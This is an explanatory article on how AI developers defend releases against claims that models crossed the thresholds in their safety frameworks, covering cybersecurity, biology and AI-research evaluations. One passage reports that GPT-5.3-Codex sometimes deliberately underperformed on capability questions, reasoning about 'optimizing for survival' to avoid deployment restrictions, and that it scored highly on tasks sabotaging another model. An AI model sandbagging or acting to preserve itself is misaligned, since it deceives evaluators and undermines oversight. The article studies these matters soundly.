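# How AI developers rebut claims that released models crossed safety thresholds

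## What is being claimed when a released model is said to have crossed a safety threshold?

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards the company will have in place at each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but related legal requirements have since followed, and OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate document for those.

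Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can compare a release with what the developer promised. When critics say that a model reached one of the dangerous levels without the promised safeguards, the developer tends to give one or more of five answers: the evidence concerns something other than what the threshold measures, the testing was unrepresentative, the safeguards were in place, the framework's wording did not require them, or comparable models were already public. The best-documented such disputes concern OpenAI in 2026.

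### Thresholds in three frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which a framework requires safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, High means roughly that the model can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Critical means that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build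 working attacks on them without human help, or that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

The safeguards OpenAI requires for a model rated High depend on the area of risk. Misuse safeguards protect against malicious users, and can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, or limiting access to vetted customers. Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that takes damaging actions on its own, and can include software that watches its actions and can stop them, or an environment without internet access. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards before release. For one at High in cybersecurity, it requires misuse safeguards for release and misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside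 the company. For one at High in AI research, it requires only security controls, such as protection against theft of the model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities that would give a model a path to severe harm if nobody acted to prevent it. Once a model reaches one, Google may release it broadly only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. That judgment is informed by a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe.

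Google's levels for weapons and cyberattacks depend on uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than they would in a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Both baselines leave out today's rival chatbots, so a model can cross either threshold even when a competitor already offers the same help.

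Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has changed its approach the most. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) paired capability levels with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold and had the ASL-3 safeguards, so a breach was easy to describe.

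Anthropic (2026) announced a restructured policy in February. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists thresholds, but beside each it has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will not commit to the industry column on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum against chemical and biological weapons. For the rest, the industry column calls for a strong argument that the risk is low and leaves room in how a developer makes it. A critic can still catch Anthropic breaking a promise under this policy, for example if it skipped one of the risk reports it owes every three to six months, but it has become harder to point to a threshold and name the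 exact safeguard that should have been in place.

### How a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold

A capability evaluation tests how well a model can do a dangerous task. Evaluators try to measure the most the model can do, because an attacker will look for that too. Their efforts to reach that limit are called elicitation, and include rewriting prompts, allowing retries or training the model further. They also build a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window may succeed with a good harness.

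OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, with the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The safeguards active when customers use the model are therefore often off during these tests. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people will find better methods after release. Google also tests conservatively, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than its own assessors did.

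OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A score above an indicative threshold is a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold, but it does not define that threshold. The company can gather more evidence through what it calls deep dives, which include laboratory studies and attempts by experts to misuse the model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The panel advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

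At the other two companies, people inside the firm also make the final decision. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. If a model reaches one but Google's assessors think the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the company may move the alert threshold. Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

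On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then gathered more evidence, which it described on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the test material in training. Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, and Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

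Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against misuse and misalignment, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Crossing a threshold, even the highest one, does not in itself breach OpenAI's framework, which permits release if the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently.

Outsiders learn about these decisions mainly from the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasons for each major release, and to describe the safeguards of any model beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarize what it publishes.

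### The accusation as an argument

A critic who says that a developer released a model past a threshold without the required safeguards is relying on four premises:

1. The framework defines a capability threshold.
2. The released model has the ability that the threshold describes.
3. The framework requires certain safeguards at that threshold.
4. Those safeguards were missing at release.

If all four premises are true, the developer broke its own policy. The critic has to establish all four, so the developer can rebut the claim by undermining any one of them. Anyone with a copy of the framework can check the first and third premises, but the company holds most of the evidence for the second and fourth.

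Premise 1 is mostly trivial, provided the critic uses the version of the text that was in force on the day of release. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would also revise its framework.

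Some thresholds describe something other than a model, contrary to what Premise 2 assumes. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic declared this threshold met based on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. A critic would be misreading the filing if they cited it as evidence that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

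The word "missing" in premise 4 is ambiguous. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a critic may mean that a safeguard was absent or that it was too weak. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they state no level of assurance. Judging by the text alone, this is fair, since the framework gives examples of how OpenAI might test a safeguard but no pass mark that an outsider could apply.

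The argument's conclusion is that a company broke a promise, which is different from saying that its model is dangerous. A company can break a promise without leaving the public worse off, and a model can do harm in an area that no threshold covers. For example, OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

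### Five answers about one invented model

Under a hypothetical developer's framework, a model called Osprey counts as High if it can break into a well-defended company network from start to finish without help. Before releasing a High model, the developer must have two safeguards: filters that block requests for attacks, and a monitor that halts the model if it starts an intrusion nobody asked for. The indicative threshold is success on seven of ten practice networks.

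The developer's staff run the test and Osprey gets into five. They rule it below High and release it with a system card that mentions the filters and no monitor. A month later an outside laboratory gives Osprey a better harness and twenty tries at each network, and it gets into eight. A critic accuses the developer of breaking its framework. These are the replies open to the company:

| Answer | What Osprey's developer might say | What the answer denies |
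|---|---|---|
| The evidence is not what the threshold measures | "The practice networks had no defenders. Our threshold is about defended ones." | Premise 2 |
| The testing was unrepresentative | "No customer runs Osprey with that harness and twenty tries." | Premise 2 |
| The safeguards were in place | "The monitor was running from the first day. We left it out of the system card." | Premise 4 |
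| The wording did not require them | "We owe a monitor only for High models that can also work for days without direction. Osprey cannot." | Premise 3 |
| Comparable models were already public | "A rival's free model gets into eight networks too." | No premise, only that the release added risk |

The reply about undefended networks is reasonable, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of success at a hard one. But the developer originally ruled Osprey below High because it had failed at the easy task, which was good evidence that it would fail at the hard one. The outside result removes that evidence. The critic has not proved that Osprey crossed the threshold, but the developer now needs another reason to think it did not, such as results from a trial against a network with defenders.

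The strength of the reply that the testing was unusual depends on what was unusual about it. If the laboratory used ordinary customer access and a harness that any competent attacker could write, the result is close to what the threshold is meant to catch. If the developer had instead lent the laboratory a version with its refusals removed, which customers cannot get, the result would still bear on premise 2, because the threshold concerns what the model is able to do. The refusals are a safeguard, so the developer may claim credit for them under premise 4.

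Dated logs could settle whether the monitor was running, if the developer let someone see them. For the answer about wording, the critic and the developer can both read the rule without logs, but they may interpret it differently, as happened over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Here the exemption also depends on a factual claim, that Osprey cannot work for days without direction, and the developer owes evidence for that as well.

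Pointing to the rival's model is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It answers the charge that Osprey made the world more dangerous, but not the charge that the developer broke its policy, unless that policy lets the developer consider rival models, as some do. Google lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors it may weigh when it judges the remaining risk. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's release on several conditions, including that it publicly acknowledges the change. Under such a clause, pointing to the rival's model becomes a denial of premise 3.

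A developer can give several answers at once, consistently arguing that Osprey did not cross the threshold and that, if it did, the monitor was running. Companies also apply safeguards as a precaution without conceding that a model has the capability; OpenAI describes a model it deployed in February 2026 as the first it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. But each answer needs its own evidence, and evidence about the monitor does not support the claim about Osprey's ability.

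### True, reasonable or untested

Suppose the developer settles on its first answer and maintains that Osprey could not break into a defended network. A year later, someone asks whether that rebuttal held up. The question can mean two things, and sometimes it has no answer.

A developer's defense can be judged on whether it was true, or on whether it was reasonable given the evidence the developer had at the time or could have obtained with proper effort. An independent laboratory might find out whether it was true by running the released version of Osprey against defended networks, with a strong harness and many attempts. If researchers invent a much better harness six months after release and Osprey then breaches those networks, the defense was false but may well have been reasonable. If the developer ran two hasty tests and guessed correctly, the defense was true but the developer was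 careless.

In other cases nobody runs the experiment, perhaps because the developer retires Osprey first or withholds the logs. The defense then remains untested, and the lack of a refutation doesn't support it. A year without incidents is also weak evidence for the defense, because a model can have an ability that no attacker has used.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a retrospective assessment by outsiders who had enough access to make one. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other unpublished data from the company. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR did not go as far as saying that they had. Whether Anthropic judged reasonably in July depends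 on the information its staff had then, not on what METR concluded in November.

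## Is a high test score the same as crossing the threshold?

Critics of a release often start from the model's test scores, because developers publish many of them. If a model outscores most human experts on a test of dangerous skills, a critic may conclude that it has crossed the matching capability threshold. The developer can reply that the test measured something other than the ability the threshold describes. In doing so, the developer denies premise 2 of the accusation, that the released model has that ability.

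OpenAI's framework allows the argument that a high test score does not prove a model crossed a threshold. Its thresholds describe real-world abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and no company can test that directly before a release. OpenAI therefore calls its automated tests "proxies" and decides by "holistic judgment", taking into account how sound the tests were.

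### What a pass and a fail can show

If every model above a threshold would pass a certain test, a model that fails is below the threshold. But a model that passes could be on either side, because some weaker models may pass too. Similarly, some people who pass a written driving test can't yet drive.

A pass still counts as evidence. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is above the threshold, and let f be the probability that a model below the threshold would pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is above the threshold once it has passed is

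p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold before it takes a test that every model above the threshold would pass. If 10% of models below the threshold would also pass, a pass raises that chance to 71%. If 80% of them would, perhaps because the test has become easy for every recent model, a pass raises it only to 24%. In both cases the developer can truthfully say that the score does not define the threshold, but in the first case it should also explain why it still thinks the model is below the threshold.

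### OpenAI's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. As it explains in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the attackers had to find advanced exploits, carry an attack through to its goal, and do so consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. The company uses three tests to look for these skills:

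| Test | What the model must do | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, professional level | Break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden string | Solving a challenge within 12 tries | Planning and running a whole campaign |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code | Solving a challenge on a single try | Other software, such as the core of an operating system |
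| Cyber range | Carry out a multi-step attack on an imitation network | At least one success in 16 tries | Defenders who might notice and interrupt, and the clutter of a real network |

Because of these gaps, OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The High threshold refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and OpenAI says even the cyber range, the most realistic of the three tests, does not yet include such a target.

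GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long coding tasks, scored 76% in November. OpenAI publicized both scores in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), yet it rated neither model High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI had better grounds for saying that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not crossed the safety threshold than the headline score of 76% suggests. That score was below the company's indicative threshold, and the model also fell short on CVE-Bench. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, slightly worse than GPT-5. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and that the results did not suggest it could automate an attack on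 a reasonably hardened target.

However, Irregular may have missed part of the model's improvement. OpenAI attributes much of that improvement to compaction, a feature that lets the model keep working after its memory for a session fills up. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and did not make full use of it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the model to be below High, but also recommended harder tests and more care to ensure that outside testers get the most out of a model.

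OpenAI's public statements also described the threshold more loosely than its framework did. In its December post, OpenAI described High as covering models that can "meaningfully assist with" complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework requires more than assistance; a model must remove bottlenecks, for example by automating an operation. A critic who relied on the post could reasonably have thought the threshold was lower than it was. But the framework is the policy, so its wording should determine whether a model has reached High.

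### One challenge between two ratings

When OpenAI launched its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, it reported a third sharp jump on one of its core cybersecurity tests. It still kept the model below High because the model was inconsistent. In the system card, OpenAI argued that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with the large-scale operations that define High.

In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the indicative thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI did not conclude that the model had the High capability, only that it could no longer rule this out. The two models compare as follows:

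| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, 34 challenges | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range, 15 scenarios | 8 solved | 12 solved |
| Irregular's network attack challenges | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular's challenges in evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved |

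The three-point gap on CVE-Bench is equivalent to about one of its 34 challenges. OpenAI ran each challenge three times, so each model had 102 runs and the gap was about three runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If OpenAI used the same pass mark for both models, it must have been above 87% and no higher than 90%, so a difference within the test's noise separated the inconsistent model from the consistent one.

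GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex matched on capture-the-flag, so most of the evidence for a real difference comes from the cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex solved five scenarios there that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. In one, it identified a modified program running on a server, found a copy, worked out how it functioned and broke into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when the testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. One of GPT-5.2-Codex's eight successes came through an unintended route that OpenAI later closed.

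The range counts a scenario as solved after one success in 16 tries, so its scores show whether a model can solve a scenario more than how consistently it does so. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex could "reliably" complete a scenario with unstable communications, but the overall scores don't show whether it was as reliable on the other eleven scenarios it solved. The account of steady progress also fits poorly with the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which solved nine of these scenarios, one more than its successor.

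A critic could therefore argue that OpenAI applied its consistency requirement too strictly to GPT-5.2-Codex. The company based the requirement on past attacks carried out by people, but an automated attacker can try many targets at little cost, so a success rate of 87% on web applications might be enough to remove a bottleneck. OpenAI counters that errors raise costs and can alert defenders. Both arguments are plausible, and CVE-Bench results can't show which is stronger because the benchmark includes no defenders.

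GPT-5.3-Codex, however, solved none of CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test, which requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. OpenAI could have cited this result to argue that its model was still below High. It published the result but applied the High safeguards anyway, so in this case it did not use the "necessary but not sufficient" argument as fully as it could have.

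Models have since begun to pass more realistic tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (May 2026) reported results from the UK government's AI Security Institute on a simulated 32-step corporate attack. Anthropic's Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No model before Mythos had completed it. OpenAI came even closer to testing a real threshold in August, when its experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. If a developer dismisses a capture-the-flag score as unrepresentative of real attacks, readers can now reasonably ask for results on tasks like these.

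### A virology test on which models beat the experts

The dispute over biological weapons is similar, except that a person would have to use the model's help to cause the harm. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model with knowledge of virology meets this threshold only if a novice can turn that knowledge into a working result.

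The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, measures knowledge of virology laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, most of which include an image. In the multiple-response version, a model must pick out every correct statement from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Human experts scored about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. They could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues.

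OpenAI's o3, released that same month, scored 42.0% in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. OpenAI later published the result in the GPT-5 system card. The model outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had nevertheless determined that o3 was below the High threshold in biology, according to the model's system card.

This reading of the test was defensible because the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material and nobody has to put the answers into practice. Another developer, Reflection, made the same point about its own model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

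Other biology tests also gave less alarming results. In one OpenAI test, models have to explain what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol after testers have inserted an error. The median expert scored 42%, and OpenAI reported in February 2026 that all the models it compared, including GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower. The same generation of models thus did better than experts at troubleshooting virology but worse at troubleshooting common protocols. A critic or developer who cites only the score that supports their side leaves out relevant evidence.

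OpenAI's later decisions make its position on o3 harder to defend. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. It acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary. Yet the agent performed much like o3 on the company's tests, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis by an outsider who tracks developers' safety claims.

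GPT-5 followed in August, and OpenAI treated it as High too. SecureBio measured it at 41.4% on the virology test, slightly below o3. OpenAI found that o3 was still its best model on the company's own test of the unwritten know-how behind biological weapons. These scores do not contradict the ratings, since no single score defines the threshold, but OpenAI cannot use better scores on these tests to explain why the rating changed.

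The agent's tools are a better explanation in its case, because a model that can act on a computer may help with tasks that a chatbot cannot. Precaution is another explanation. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not say for sure that it was dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason to protect the agent, but it also raises the question of why the company was confident enough to release o3 as below High three months earlier.

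### Do the scores predict what novices can do?

Two trials published in February 2026 are directly relevant to this question because both gave novices access to o3 and other models from 2025. One measured whether novices could use the models to answer hard questions at a computer, and the other tested novices in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran the computer trial with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of problems, sometimes for up to 13 hours. Some had only the internet, while others also had several leading models. The models raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high.

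On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. But novices with the models often did worse than the models alone, which suggests that some of the models' knowledge did not reach the users. Only ten people in the trial, all from fields outside science and technology, did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without the models. On a long virology design problem, for which every participant received a key scientific paper, the models gave no advantage.

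The laboratory trial was larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks modeled on the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

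Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the average benefit at about 1.4 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the benefit could have been nil or considerable.

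Hong and colleagues offer reasons why strong test scores did not lead to finished work. Experts write the questions on biology tests in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. But some novices may have used the models badly, since two in five people with access never uploaded an image for the models to examine.

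This result gives some support to OpenAI's position on o3. Of the published trials discussed here, this one comes closest to testing the High threshold, which concerns novices and compares a model with tools from 2021, before modern chatbots. The internet-only group approximates that baseline reasonably well. The other group had access to a model with expert-level scores but did not clearly complete more work.

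The support is weak, however, because so few people finished in either group. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also made the work easier than a real attempt in some respects, by supplying an equipped laboratory and splitting the process into separate tasks. It did not include more experienced people, who might get more from the models. Its results concern models from mid-2025, so a developer cannot use them to defend a much stronger model released in late 2026.

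The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets the two trials together as evidence that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is the most natural interpretation, though the trials differed in their tasks, length and participants. Both kinds of work matter for a threshold about making a weapon, and a large improvement in planning could still be important if someone else does the laboratory work.

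Even a much larger trial would not settle the dispute on its own, because OpenAI's framework gives no number for "meaningful" assistance. If AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, reasonable people could disagree about whether that meets the threshold. Anthropic has used measured uplift more directly. It ran trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues report that the results contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies and gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Planning on paper is still a proxy, but it at least involves a person using the model to attempt a task.

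### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework has separate terms for a warning and a crossing. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical capability level. It reported the same result for Gemini 3 Pro later that year and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026.

A model can trigger an alert without reaching the critical level, but when several releases in a row trigger it, the alert is little help in judging how close each one is to that level. Google's defense of each release depends on what further evidence it gathered after the alert and how much of that evidence outsiders can see.

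### When nothing could trigger the threshold

Replying that a test is only a proxy becomes a problem when a developer trusts low scores and dismisses high ones. Companies used to cite models' poor performance against experts as evidence that the models were safe. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that models now beat experts on most biology tests, so those tests alone can no longer rule out danger. A developer in this position, like the maker of the invented model Osprey, needs a new reason to think that its model is below the threshold.

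OpenAI's cybersecurity argument avoids this problem better than its argument about o3. In November 2025, before any of its models had passed all three of its cybersecurity tests, the company said that passing them was necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so it did not invent the distinction to excuse a high score. It also named the abilities that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was missing and had outside evidence to support this. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, OpenAI applied the High safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level.

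That last step keeps the threshold usable. If a model fails a test that any High model would pass, the developer can call it below High. If it passes every such test, the developer treats it as High until better evidence shows otherwise. Under this rule, the developer can still say that passing is "not sufficient" to be sure a model is High, but can't use that uncertainty to justify missing safeguards. The rule requires the developer to fix its pass marks in advance and to show that passing each test is necessary for a model to be High, and the three-point gap on CVE-Bench shows how much can depend on both.

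In biology, a developer could make the threshold almost impossible to trigger by demanding direct proof. Nobody can ethically ask novices to build a weapon, and proof from a real attack would come too late. The alternative is to run trials with harmless materials and agree beforehand which results would matter. Experts and experienced forecasters have begun to estimate how such results would change the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as high.

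Time is a practical obstacle to running a trial before each release. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The METR post therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which large developers can afford. Companies would build safeguards in advance and decide which results would require them. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the protections on a model it still controlled, but not on one whose weights anyone can download.

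## Can staff judgment settle the matter when the tests no longer do?

OpenAI and Anthropic also set thresholds for models that speed up AI research. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, dangerous abilities could appear faster than a company can find and guard against them. A model can cross such a threshold without any customer misusing it, because the speedup happens inside the company. The developer's staff are best placed to notice it, but they also have a stake in the answer.

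OpenAI's framework rates a model High in this area if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. The High definition describes an effect on a whole research staff, which no test of a single model measures directly. It also describes an assistant, so a model that needs human direction can still qualify. The baseline stays at 2024, so researchers judging a new model should not treat the AI help they have since grown used to as normal.

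### How OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High capability in cybersecurity. It said it could rule out High capability in AI research, and cited two tests. Monorepo-Bench gives the model a copy of a large internal code repository and a description of a needed change. The model edits the files, and hidden tests check whether the new code works. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance or a subtle bug. The model gets the code and the records of the affected runs, and has one attempt to explain the cause.

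GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessors on Monorepo-Bench and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. In the system card, OpenAI shortened the threshold to the equivalent of "a performant mid-career research engineer". The framework defines the threshold by the model's effect on every researcher, and the two tests fit the shorter version better.

A low score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A does not rule out the High level, because a High model might well fail that test. Each problem had held up a team at OpenAI for more than a day, so a good mid-career engineer working alone might fail many of them too. Monorepo-Bench is closer to such an engineer's everyday work, so a poor score there would be better evidence that a model is below High. But OpenAI gives no pass mark for either test in its discussion, so readers have to take its word that the scores were low enough.

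The ruling also depends on the model having performed as well as it could. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo's examples came from subjects such as biology and chemistry, so they don't prove that the model held back on research engineering.

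Apollo also gave the model short machine-learning tasks in which it had to sabotage another model, for example by training a hidden flaw into it. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo counted the best of ten tries, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it outperformed human practitioners. The tasks were isolated, came with explicit instructions, and were much simpler than a real research project. But the results do show relevant technical skill, and Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest on what a model cannot do.

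In its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The company's coding team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that it had been amazing to watch how much faster the team shipped the model by using it.

This does not contradict the ruling. Ordinary software tools are also instrumental in building a model, and the announcement concerned one team and did not measure the time saved. But OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests the same kind of work, debugging training runs and explaining odd results, and OpenAI praised the model for this work in one document and cited its weakness at it in another. Both accounts could be true if the model handled many routine faults and few of the hardest ones, but there is no figure for the share of routine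 faults it handled.

### New tests for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI rated its three GPT-5.6 models below High and replaced both tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top to be distinguished. Some of the OpenAI-Proof Q&A problems had turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions.

That admission weakens the February ruling. OpenAI did not say how many of the 20 problems were unsolvable, but if five were, a perfect engineer would have scored 75%. Monorepo-Bench may already have been too easy in February. The comparison between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex still holds, since both models faced the same flawed problems, but it shows only that the newer model was no better, not that either was below High.

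The new suite has five tests:

| Test | What the model must do | Limits that OpenAI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days | Models still fix only a subset |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | None beyond the need to catch invalid shortcuts |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model on one processor | Says little about training at the largest scale |
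| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model within five hours | GPT-5.6 models often fell back on a few strategies |
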